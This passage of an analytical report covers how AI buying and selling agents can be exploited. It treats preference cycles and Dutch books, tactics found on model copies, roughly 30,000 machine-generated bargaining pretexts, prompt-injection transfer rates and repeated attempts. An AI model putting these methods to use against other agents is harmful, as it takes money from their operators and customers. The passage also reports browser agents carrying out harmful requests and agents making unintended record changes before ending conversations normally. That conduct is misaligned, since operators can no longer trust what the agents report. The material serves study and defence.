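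A cycle like this could be an accident of random sampling, so Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking plus random error could explain the answers. If it could, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. But breaking the rule doesn't always create a cycle. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time, breaks the rule, but its usual choices still rank A first, B second and C third. The share of answers an exploiter could use is therefore smaller than the test results suggest.

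Chawla and colleagues think such a model behaves as if it held several consistent rankings and switched between them on different occasions. The number of rankings varied a lot. Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had a single ranking in three of the four tasks, but about three rankings when judging jokes. A cycle made from several rankings may appear only in the majority of answers, so on any particular occasion the agent may refuse one of the exploiter's three trades.

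An exploiter can also vary the number of options. PrefGraph tested GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, on office decisions with two or three possible actions. The model chose to give a job applicant a phone interview rather than put them on hold, but it chose the hold when rejection was added as a third option. Human shoppers are also drawn to the middle option. A seller who found this pattern in a shopping agent might charge it for a swap, then add an option that nobody wants and charge it to swap back.

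Ordinary purchases can also reveal inconsistent preferences. Suppose bread costs 2 dollars and milk 1 dollar on Monday, and an agent buys four loaves and two cartons for 10 dollars. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys two loaves and four cartons, again for 10 dollars. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost 8 dollars. A trader who foresaw this could buy each basket on the day it costs 8 dollars and sell it to the agent on the day it costs 10, for a profit of 4 dollars on 20 dollars of sales.

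Economists have built indices of inconsistency from such hypothetical profits. Andrews mentions these as an alternative but bases his test on an older index, because the profit figures can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. The older index is the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear, so 1 means almost no contradictions, and the agent that bought bread and milk would score 0.8. The evidence so far is more favourable to language models on purchases than on probabilities. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this index and did better than people in comparable tests. But that experiment used only two goods at a time, which leaves less room for contradictions than a supermarket does.

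### When choices and prices disagree

A preregistered experiment from May 2026 used 25,920 calls to four models to test whether they show the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In one session, a model chose between a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize. In two others, it named a selling price for each bet.

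Let c be the share of choices that went to the safer bet, and v the chance that the model priced the safer bet higher. The inconsistency rate is then

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If the model chooses the safer bet 80 percent of the time but prices it higher only 35 percent of the time, its choices and prices disagree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The average rate was 48.4 percent with the models' reasoning at its lowest setting and 30.7 percent at its highest.

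These figures should be compared with the 50 percent that a model would score by answering every question with a coin toss. The gap between c and v is more informative because it is the smallest amount of disagreement consistent with the answers, however one pairs choices with prices. The gap is zero for the coin-tossing model, but for the four models it averaged 34.2 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 27.1 at the highest. More reasoning therefore removed much of the random disagreement but less of the systematic kind.

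Most of the errors also went in the same direction. At the lowest setting, choosing the safer bet while pricing the riskier one higher accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 points. An exploiter could therefore guess which way a model would reverse before questioning it, and prepare the same three trades that Lichtenstein made with the student. The experiment used only separate sessions, so it does not show how often a model would reverse itself within one conversation.

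Models' price estimates for ordinary goods are inconsistent in a similar way. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate, from a description of a customer's tastes, what that customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. This is close to what a shopping agent does when it estimates how much its owner would spend. In some sessions, the model estimated the most the customer would pay for one item. In others, it compared two offers and estimated how much the price of the second would have to change to make them equally attractive. If a customer would pay up to 200 dollars for one room and 260 for another, and both cost 180, the price of the second would have to rise by 60 dollars.

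Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They then looked for the set of values that came closest to reproducing all the averages. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was between 1.6 and 6.1 percent of the listed prices. For hotels it was between 18.9 and 44.9 percent. They also compared the two kinds of question directly, on 48 pairs of offers:

| Model | Remaining error on hotels, in dollars | Pairs where the two methods clearly disagreed | Pairs where they favoured opposite offers |
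|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 109 | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 104 | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 128 | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 198 | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 247 | 42% | 2.1% |

Outright reversals were fairly rare, but an agent can be money-pumped without one. Suppose an agent consistently ranks room C above B and B above A. It would pay 30 dollars to move from A to B and another 30 to move from B to C, but only 40 to move straight from A to C. The exploiter charges it 30 dollars for each upgrade, then pays it 40 to go back from C to A. The agent is in its original room and 20 dollars poorer, although its ranking contains no cycle. An agent is safe from such pumps only if its valuations add up to zero around every closed loop of trades. Ford and colleagues checked some of these loops and found clear violations in 6 percent for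 Qwen 3.6 27B and 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show that the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. It also assumes that an extra dollar always matters the same amount, which is reasonable for a small price difference but less so for an apartment that takes up most of the customer's budget.

### From inconsistent answers to lost money

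Nobody lost money in these experiments, because the stock forecasts were not offers to trade and the hotel rooms were not for sale. An exploiter has to get past several obstacles to turn an inconsistent answer into a real loss.

An agent may not act on the probabilities it states. Andrews cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. An agent that says 60 percent may refuse a bet at 60 cents, or accept a worse one. Andrews describes a test that would avoid this problem. Models would divide a budget among investments, and researchers would check whether any single set of beliefs and tastes fits their choices. He found no published study that had run such a test on a language model. Until someone does, stated probabilities are only indirect evidence of what an agent would do with money.

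Trading costs would cancel many of the smaller profits. GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit reached 1 percent of the stake on only six of the 100 stock-days, so a fee of 1 cent per dollar of face value would wipe out the average profit on the other 94. An agent can protect itself in the same way by buying slightly below its stated probability and selling slightly above it. In the stock example, a margin of 1.113 cents per 1-dollar ticket is enough. The exploiter would then pay 41.11 and 39.44 cents for the two parts and receive 80.56 cents for the whole, leaving no profit beyond a rounding error. As Dragonevskiy explains, an agent is safe from a sure loss if a coherent set of probabilities fits between its buying and selling prices. The margin it needs equals its arbitrage profit, which averages a fifth of a cent for GPT-OSS-120B but about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, a margin few customers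 would accept.

Limits on trade size have a similar effect. If an agent may stake no more than 100 dollars on a set of tickets, the average Dutch book against GPT-OSS-120B earns 21 cents, less than the 70 cents the questions cost. The exploiter must also complete every trade. If it buys the two parts and the agent then declines to buy the whole, the exploiter is left with two ordinary bets that may lose.

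How long an inconsistency stays useful to an exploiter depends on its subject. A Dutch book about tomorrow's share price expires tomorrow, so the exploiter then has to search for a new one. A preference cycle among cameras or hotel rooms can last as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. Preference cycles are therefore better for an exploiter who wants to spread the cost of one search over many trades.

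A consistent agent can still be exploited. As Andrews and Sarkar observe, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent, so no Dutch book works against them. But anyone who knows a little about the stock market could take the forecaster's money by betting against the forecast. An exploiter with better information than the agent doesn't need to look for inconsistencies.

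### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are exploitable because of how they work. On his account, a model asked for a probability produces an answer that is likely to come next in the text, rather than weighing the possibilities as a rational forecaster would. The likeliest answers to different questions may be inconsistent with each other.

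His example concerns two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. The model is torn between three views of how likely they are:

| Weight the model gives the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if the model always gives the likeliest answer, it will give 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and only 30 percent for "A or B", because two of the views, with a combined weight of 0.6, agree on that last figure. The exploiter then sells the agent a 100-dollar ticket on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and buys one on "A or B" from it for 30. The agent loses 40 dollars whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the three views and answer 21, 25 and 46 percent, which is coherent.

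The argument about preferences has the same structure. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a weight of 0.6. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters with consistent rankings produce a circular majority. Chawla and colleagues explain the cycles in their data the same way. Goldstein adds that choosing answers at random according to their weights, as chatbots usually do, makes the problem worse, because the model can then contradict itself whenever it gives weight to two different rankings.

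Goldstein's argument depends on the model remaining uncertain. If one view had more than half the weight, its answers would always be the most likely, and a model that always gave the most likely answer would be coherent. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to persist because spreading probability over several continuations is the best way to predict varied text. But Andrews and Sarkar set GPT-OSS-120B to sample at random, and it still gave identical answers on all five passes in 95 percent of cases. It seems to have put nearly all the weight on one answer to most questions, yet its answers were incoherent, so Goldstein's mechanism can't be the main explanation for the incoherence.

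A next-word predictor can also make the averaged figure its most likely answer. Developers can train a model that reasons before it replies to work out that A has a probability of 21 percent and say so, while still choosing words by their probability. Goldstein's conclusion therefore applies to models whose answers reflect competing views in their training text, not to every system that produces one word at a time.

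Goldstein allows for an exception within a single conversation, where a model can read its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them. The results of Filbry and colleagues suggest that strong models mostly do this. This protects an agent as long as all the related trades take place in the same session, but an exploiter can avoid the protection by making each trade in a new session.

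Even where the argument holds, it doesn't establish how much an exploiter can gain. An agent is open to a Dutch book even if the arbitrage profit is only a hundredth of a cent per dollar staked, but an exploiter who paid 5 cents for each of 14 questions would have to stake 7,000 dollars to recover the 70 cents spent on them.

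## Whether a weakness found on a copy works on deployed agents

An exploiter who finds a weakness on a copy earns money only by using it on deployed agents, so the gain depends on how well the tactic transfers. Suppose a sales pitch gets an extra 20 dollars out of the copy in one attempt in 50, but out of deployed agents in only one attempt in 500. If each attempt costs 5 cents, the exploiter would expect from the copy's results to make an average of 35 cents per attempt, but would lose an average of 1 cent per attempt on deployed agents.

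Nearly every tactic would transfer from an exact copy, but real copies lack some of the deployed agent's parts.

### Three kinds of copy

| Copy | Who else sees the questions | What the exploiter still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | The operator's instructions, tools and spending limits, and any later training or updates |
| The same model behind a paid interface | The model's provider | The operator's instructions, tools and spending limits, and notice of the next update |
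| A different model used as a stand-in | Nobody, or the stand-in's provider | All of the above, and the deployed model's weights |

An exploiter who has downloaded a model's weights can train an opponent against the copy as well as query it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a seller model learned to bargain against an unmodified buyer model. With one training method, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the average deal lost the buyer money. The seller relied heavily on conversation. In one version of the test, blocking its messages so that it could only make offers cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 63 percent to 2.5 percent. The seller faced the same buyer model in training and in the test, which made transfer easy.

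The provider of a paid interface can close a suspicious account or replace the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that withdrawing a widely used model can change the risks of many businesses at once. An exploiter's collection of tactics can therefore suddenly lose its value.

The operator's private instructions can matter as much as the weights. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell products such as cars and electronics, and wrote each buyer's budget into its instructions. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions told them to get the lowest price. An exploiter who gives its copy a budget of $1,000 when the deployed agent has $600 may therefore find that the copy concedes more than the deployed agent would.

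Some of those buyers also overspent, because the budget was only a sentence in their instructions. A limit in the payment software would have stopped them, but an exploiter can't tell from a copy whether an operator has set one.

Tools can also make a deployed agent easier to exploit than a copy without them. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* found that older models such as GPT-4o refused harmful requests as chatbots but carried them out when they controlled a web browser. A tactic that fails on the copy may therefore still work on the agent.

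### When the copy is a different model

An exploiter who doesn't know which model an agent runs on, or can't get access to it, has to practise on another one. The best data on whether this works come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. After a public competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten weak models worked mainly on other weak models, so a small, cheap model is a poor stand-in for a strong one. These percentages may not apply to negotiation, because following a hidden instruction is different from accepting a bad deal.

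A stand-in for a deployed agent need not come from the same company. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in this remaining behaviour, while having the same maker made no clear difference. About half of the variation in this behaviour was common to the models, though seven models are a small sample.

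Some tactics don't need a close copy of the target. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to divide its attention among several simulated buyers, and the seller still did well against buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and budgets. Skills like looking for the buyer with the most money work on almost anybody. A close copy is more useful for finding a weakness peculiar to one model.

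### Thirty thousand bargaining tactics

In May 2026, Microsoft Research published *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a search for odd weaknesses. Huang, Payne and colleagues first had a language model write roughly 30,000 bargaining tactics based on 2,500 Wikipedia articles. The articles covered psychology and marketing, but also subjects unrelated to bargaining, such as climate science and ancient trade routes. Many of the tactics were absurd pretexts for a low price, such as invented rules, emergencies or technical constraints.

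The second stage was a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth 4 dollars to it. The buyer had 30 dollars and valued each bean at 8 dollars, so any price between 4 and 8 dollars left both better off. They had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. The buyer was always GPT-5, and its instructions included one of the tactics. Huang and colleagues counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than 4 dollars a bean.

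| Seller | Buyer's instructions | Interactions in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No special tactic | None in 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generated tactics | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | Generated tactics | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Generated tactics | 17.1% |

The difference between the two GPT-5 results is probably not due to chance. If GPT-5 also lost 0.5 percent of games without the tactics, the probability of it losing none of 1,000 games would be less than 1 percent. Huang and colleagues published this comparison only for GPT-5, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may come from bad bargaining rather than the tactics.

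They also report that the sellers handled familiar tactics well, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority. Their explanation is that safety training covers tricks that work on people, and few people would fall for these pretexts. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits their observation that models suggested mostly conventional tactics when asked for hostile ones without an article.

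The percentages are averages over many tactics, and an exploiter would want to know how the successes were distributed among them. Suppose each of 30,000 tactics is tried once on GPT-5 and 150 succeed. Those 150 might always work while the rest never do, or every tactic might work about once in 200 attempts. The exploiter can find out by running each of the 150 another ten times. It would see 1,500 more successes if they always work, but only seven or eight if they had succeeded by chance. At an assumed 5 cents a negotiation, the first round costs 1,500 dollars and the second 75. Huang and colleagues describe the tactics as reliable but give no success rates for individual ones. If none is reliable, the exploiter can only keep trying at a low success rate.

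The results also show how misleading a stand-in can be. If each success earned $20, an exploiter who practised on Qwen3-4B would expect to average $3.42 per attempt, but would average only 10 cents against GPT-5.

### Results on newer models

A few days later, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1 as buyers. They nearly always closed the deal with an ordinary seller, but at or near the highest price they could accept. Extra instructions to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable price) to 1 (the best).

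Other tests used manipulative counterparties, some with absurd generated tactics. Buyers refused to deal with some of these sellers. When they did negotiate, they did about as badly as before, but their scores were already near zero and had little room to fall. In meeting scheduling, where the agents started with higher scores, manipulation substantially lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models are therefore not immune, but these results don't give a rate of outright losses to compare with the coffee market.

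*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did count outright errors, in a test that put 13 models each through the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never broke their own price limit or another basic rule, so the true rate for each is probably below one in 600. Grok 4.20 broke one in 1.5 percent of negotiations and Qwen3.6-Plus in 2.1 percent. But the opponent followed fixed rules and didn't search for weaknesses, so a clean record doesn't show that a model would resist 30,000 strange pretexts.

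Loss rates also depend on the counterpart. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. In some, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so at least one of them would lose from any deal. GPT-4.1 sellers took a loss in 2.3 percent of these cases on average, but in 11.5 percent when the buyer was OpenAI's o3. Sellers running on o3 never did. Every agent had been told to calculate a deal's result before accepting it. An operator who tests its agent only against mild opponents will therefore underestimate the risk of such losses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise predicts that a more capable agent will be better at finding a flaw in its counterpart and building a strategy around it.

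If newer models mostly keep to their limits but concede nearly everything up to them, the limit is the most valuable thing for an exploiter to know. The exploiter can't learn it from a copy, because the operator sets it privately. But they can use a copy to learn how the agent behaves as an offer approaches its limit, then look for the same behaviour in the deployed agent.

### One discovery, many customers

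A weakness that some people share may be absent in others. In Chu and Chu's experiment, 29 of 83 people reversed their preferences on the first pair of bets, so a trader relying on that reversal would have failed with the other 54. If 10,000 shops use the same model with similar instructions, a tactic that reliably works on one will probably work on most of them. The 1,575 dollars spent on the two rounds of testing would then come to about 16 cents per shop.

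Models seem to have stable bargaining habits. Zhang and colleagues sorted their 13 models into five styles, such as accepting quickly or making a demanding first offer and holding firm. No model changed style when the type of opponent changed. When the researchers replaced the invented goods with products and prices from Amazon, the ranking of 11 models by results barely changed. Habits that persist across opponents and products are likely to persist across customers, unless the operators' instructions override them.

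A single weakness may also work on many deployed agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent. It also describes a security flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, which shows that agents can share a weakness through the software around the model as well as through the weights. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats failures of agents with the same base model as almost perfectly correlated. That is a cautious assumption for a bank's risk department, but it probably overstates the correlation between bargaining agents, whose budgets and instructions differ.

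Models from different companies may be less varied than they seem. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure this. Their measure is k/M, where M is the number of models in a group and k is the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of them. For example, if a market has 20 shopping agents and the chosen share is 85 percent, the attacks must defeat 17 agents. If all the agents are identical, one attack is enough and the result is 1/20, or 0.05. If every agent needs its own attack, the result is 17/20, or 0.85.

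Values were lower in groups of language models that had learned from the outputs of one stronger model, a common practice called distillation. In a small experiment with image classifiers, training on a common teacher's answers reduced the number of attacks needed, although individual classifiers were about as easy to attack as before. An operator who tests only its own agent would miss this change. The attacks made small alterations to the input, so the experiments don't show how widely a bargaining tactic would work.

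### What defenders can do with copies

An operator can run the same search before an exploiter does, and on a more accurate copy. The operator has the real instructions, tools and limits, so it doesn't have to guess the budget or worry about a ban. Huang and colleagues recommend that defenders generate tactics from outside sources, because defenders who write rules from intuition alone might struggle to think of them.

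A defender who tests only with its own model may miss the same things the model misses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that overlooks a flaw when writing a program tends to overlook it again when testing the program. Wikipedia articles help, and so does a tester built on a different model.

Even a long search can miss tactics that work. If an agent withstands 30,000 different tactics, the defender can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 tactics of that kind would succeed. The search costs 1,500 dollars at 5 cents a negotiation. An exploiter drawing on similar tactics would expect to need at least 10,000 negotiations, or 500 dollars, to find one that works, which is not much to pay if it works on thousands of customers. The confidence limit doesn't cover tactics from a source the defender never tried.

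Defenders have better records of an agent's losses than of a person's. A shopkeeper talked into a bad deal can give only a partial account of what happened, but an agent's operator can store every message, offer and tool result, then replay the negotiation from any point to see which message changed the outcome. The training system described in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records everything each agent saw and did.

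Hua and colleagues also show that developers can correct poor bargaining through training. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling, after which it scored 0.627 on average, compared with 0.619 for the much larger GPT-5.1. Training raised the share of negotiations in which the model, as a buyer, opened with an offer below its target price from 3 percent to 78 percent. Training on one kind of negotiation helped with others of similar structure, but not with different ones. Correcting an agent's price haggling may therefore leave it weak at other tasks. The tests did not measure resistance to generated pretexts.

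Operators can prevent outright losses more simply, by having software enforce a limit. If the coffee market's software had rejected every sale below $4 a bean, none of the 30,000 tactics could have caused a seller a loss, even if nobody knew what the tactics were. This works wherever the operator can express the limit as a number, but it doesn't stop a seller from accepting $4.01 from a buyer willing to pay $8.

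### Who gains more

Copies make it less expensive for both exploiters and providers to search for weaknesses, and both can spread the cost over many customers. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how long a weakness lasts after an exploiter starts using it. For example, an exploiter might spend 1,500 dollars finding a pitch that works once in 200 attempts, earns 20 dollars when it works, and costs 5 cents to try. Trying it once a day on each of 10,000 agents would make 500 dollars a day after the cost of the attempts. Including the cost of the search, the exploiter would lose 500 dollars if the provider corrected the model after two days, but make 13,500 dollars if the correction took 30 days.

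A shop with one agent loses 20 dollars about once in 200 days, so it is unlikely to notice and has little reason to read the full record in its files. The model's provider, or a group of operators who share warnings, could have access to all the records and would then see 50 similar losses a day. The provider can correct the weights for everyone, but its customers bear the losses, so it may not treat them as urgent. An operator with thousands of agents has the records and also bears the losses, so it is in a better position to defend itself.

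A correction protects only the copies that receive it. The provider of a hosted model can replace it for all customers at once, though some may stay on an older version because the new one disrupts their other work. If the developer has released the weights, each operator has to install the correction itself, and the exploiter can keep using the old tactic on those who don't. As soon as the corrected model is available, the exploiter can also test which tactics still work on it.

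## Repeating a request until the answer is favourable

A tactic that rarely works can still make money if the exploiter can keep trying it. Suppose the traveller from the hotel example asks to pay 160 dollars for the 180-dollar room, and random sampling makes the assistant agree to one request in 200. If the assistant is stateless and nobody stops her from asking again in new windows, she will eventually get the room at that price.

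This is a search, like ringing several shops to find a low price, except that she asks the same hotel every time. Her gain depends on how often the answer is favourable, how much time or money each try takes, and how many tries the hotel allows.

### The chance of at least one success

If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

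1 − (1 − p)^N

In the coffee market, GPT-5 accepted losing deals from buyers with strange tactics at a rate of 0.5 percent. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate is 39 percent after 100 tries. It passes 50 percent at the 139th try and 95 percent at the 598th.

If each try succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p tries on average, which is 200 here. Its average cost is c/p, where c is the cost of a try. At 5 cents a try, the traveller spends an average of 10 dollars to save 20, and she doesn't have to know why the assistant occasionally agrees.

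If she is sure of p, a run of refusals is no reason to stop. After 300 refusals, the next try still has a 0.5 percent chance of success, and a success still costs a further 10 dollars on average. But she is unlikely to be sure. Suppose nine in ten assistants have the weakness and the tenth never agrees. Each refusal makes it more likely that she is talking to one that never agrees. After about 438 refusals, the assistant is equally likely to be either kind. The next try then brings in 5 cents on average, which only covers its cost, so she should give up.

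### When tries are not independent

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) emphasise in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that repeated tries are independent only for a given task. In their example, an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on one task and 80 percent on another, and the first task comes up three times as often. The average success rate is 35 percent. Ten independent tries at 35 percent would produce at least one success 98.7 percent of the time, but ten tries at whichever task comes up do so only 91.9 percent of the time. Differences in success rate between tasks always lower the figure in this way, because extra tries on easy tasks are wasted.

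In an extreme case, one hotel assistant in 200 always agrees to 160 dollars and the others never do. The average rate of agreement is again 0.5 percent, but asking the same assistant twice is pointless, so the traveller should try each hotel once.

On any single task, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average of this chance over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, following a power law, if enough of the tasks have success rates close to zero. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average chance that all N tries fail is 1/(N + 1). After ten tries, that is still 9 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for ten independent tries at a single task with a 50 percent success rate.

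Developers' tests of prompt injection show the same slowing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a model from late 2025, and VentureBeat gives them for its successor from February 2026. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 5 covers that model and an OpenAI model. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

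| Model | One attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The tests differed, so the table is not a ranking. Results also depend heavily on the setting. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

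An attacker's chance of success can vary widely between situations. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 situations where Claude Opus 5 operated a computer, and 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, came from the same situation, where the success rate was about 7.5 percent. An operator who read only the average would think the agent was slightly vulnerable everywhere and miss its serious weakness in one situation.

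Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the exploiter. Suppose exactly one of 200 possible wordings works, and it always works. Someone who picks a wording at random each time has a 39 percent chance of success within 100 tries and 63 percent within 200. Someone who never repeats a failed wording has a 50 percent chance within 100 tries and is certain to succeed by the 200th. An exploiter who also learns from the refusals which kind of wording comes closest will need even fewer tries.

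Anthropic therefore lets its test attackers refine their methods, and acknowledges that this gives them an advantage over real attackers, who usually can't practise on the target and are more likely to be detected with each further attempt. For the traveller, a one-in-1,000 risk per try of losing an account worth 50 dollars adds 5 cents to c, the cost per try, which would wipe out her profit.

### Holding out for a better price

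Often the agent names a price, and the exploiter has to decide whether to take it or ask again. According to search theory, the branch of economics and statistics that deals with such decisions, the exploiter should fix a threshold z in advance and accept the first offer worth more than z.

*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on when to stop searching, derives the threshold for somebody selling a house. In the *Applications. Markov Models* version, each bid costs c to obtain, and the bids are independent draws from a known distribution. Refusing a bid puts the seller back where she began, apart from the money already spent. The value of continuing is therefore the same at every stage. Call it z. She should accept any bid above z and refuse any bid below it. One more bid costs c, and it improves on z only when it exceeds it, so z has to satisfy

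E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where X is the value of the next offer and E stands for the average. At the threshold, the expected gain from one more try exactly equals its cost.

Suppose an agent's offers are worth between 0 and 100 dollars to the exploiter, with all values equally likely. The chance that an offer beats z is (100 − z)/100, and one that does beats it by (100 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives (100 − z)²/200 = c, so

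z = 100 − √(200c)

| Cost of a try, in dollars | Lowest offer worth taking | Average number of tries | Average offer taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98 | 50 | 99 |
| 1 | 86 | 7 | 93 |
| 10 | 55 | 2.2 | 78 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

The agent makes offers worth 50 on average. When each try costs 2 cents, the exploiter spends a dollar on 50 tries and ends up with an offer worth 99, but when each try costs 50 dollars, it accepts the first offer. The agent behaves the same way in both cases.

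The rule assumes that the exploiter knows how the offers are distributed. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* examines when similar rules hold for a seller who has to learn the distribution from the offers. An exploiter with a good copy of the agent can mostly avoid this problem by first collecting a thousand quotes from the copy, which costs 50 dollars at 5 cents each. If the copy always quotes the same price, there is no point in asking the deployed agent twice.

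When tries are cheap, an exploiter can repeat a request until the agent makes a rare mistake, instead of accepting its usual answer. Suppose a shop's agent quotes 100 dollars for a kettle 199 times out of 200, and 80 dollars the other time. Its average price is 99.90 dollars, which would satisfy most shopkeepers, but an exploiter who keeps asking pays 80. If each try costs 5 cents, though, a mistake that occurs less than once in 400 quotes costs more to find, on average, than the 20 dollars it saves.

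### Success at least once and success every time

Tests of AI agents increasingly report both pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it completes in all k attempts. The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces the stricter measure to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. On its retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts but succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25 percent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

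*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and software checked whether the final records were correct.

| Model | One attempt | At least once in 20 | Every time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
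| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |

The last column is estimated from each task's success rate and can be slightly too high. By direct count, Kimi-K3 completed 68 tasks, or 13 percent, on all 20 attempts.

Someone who uses an agent to look for a mathematical proof can discard the failures, so one success is enough. But a hotel whose assistant deals with strangers has to worry about every attempt, because an exploiter needs only one failure. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look about equally good on a single attempt. Over 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, however, Astra either always or never succeeded on 378 tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 99. Astra failed at least once on 276 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 439. An exploiter therefore gains much more by retrying against an agent like Kimi-K3, although a failure by an agent like Astra is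 easier to repeat.

Most of these failures would not earn anybody money. The simulated customers were cooperative, and the most common problem was that the agent couldn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup. But failures that change records are also common. Li and colleagues analysed about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that 43 percent made an extra, unintended change to the records. In 81 percent, the agent altered something and then ended the conversation normally, so an operator who watches only for crashes and error messages would miss most of the failures.

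### A prize for changing an agent's mind

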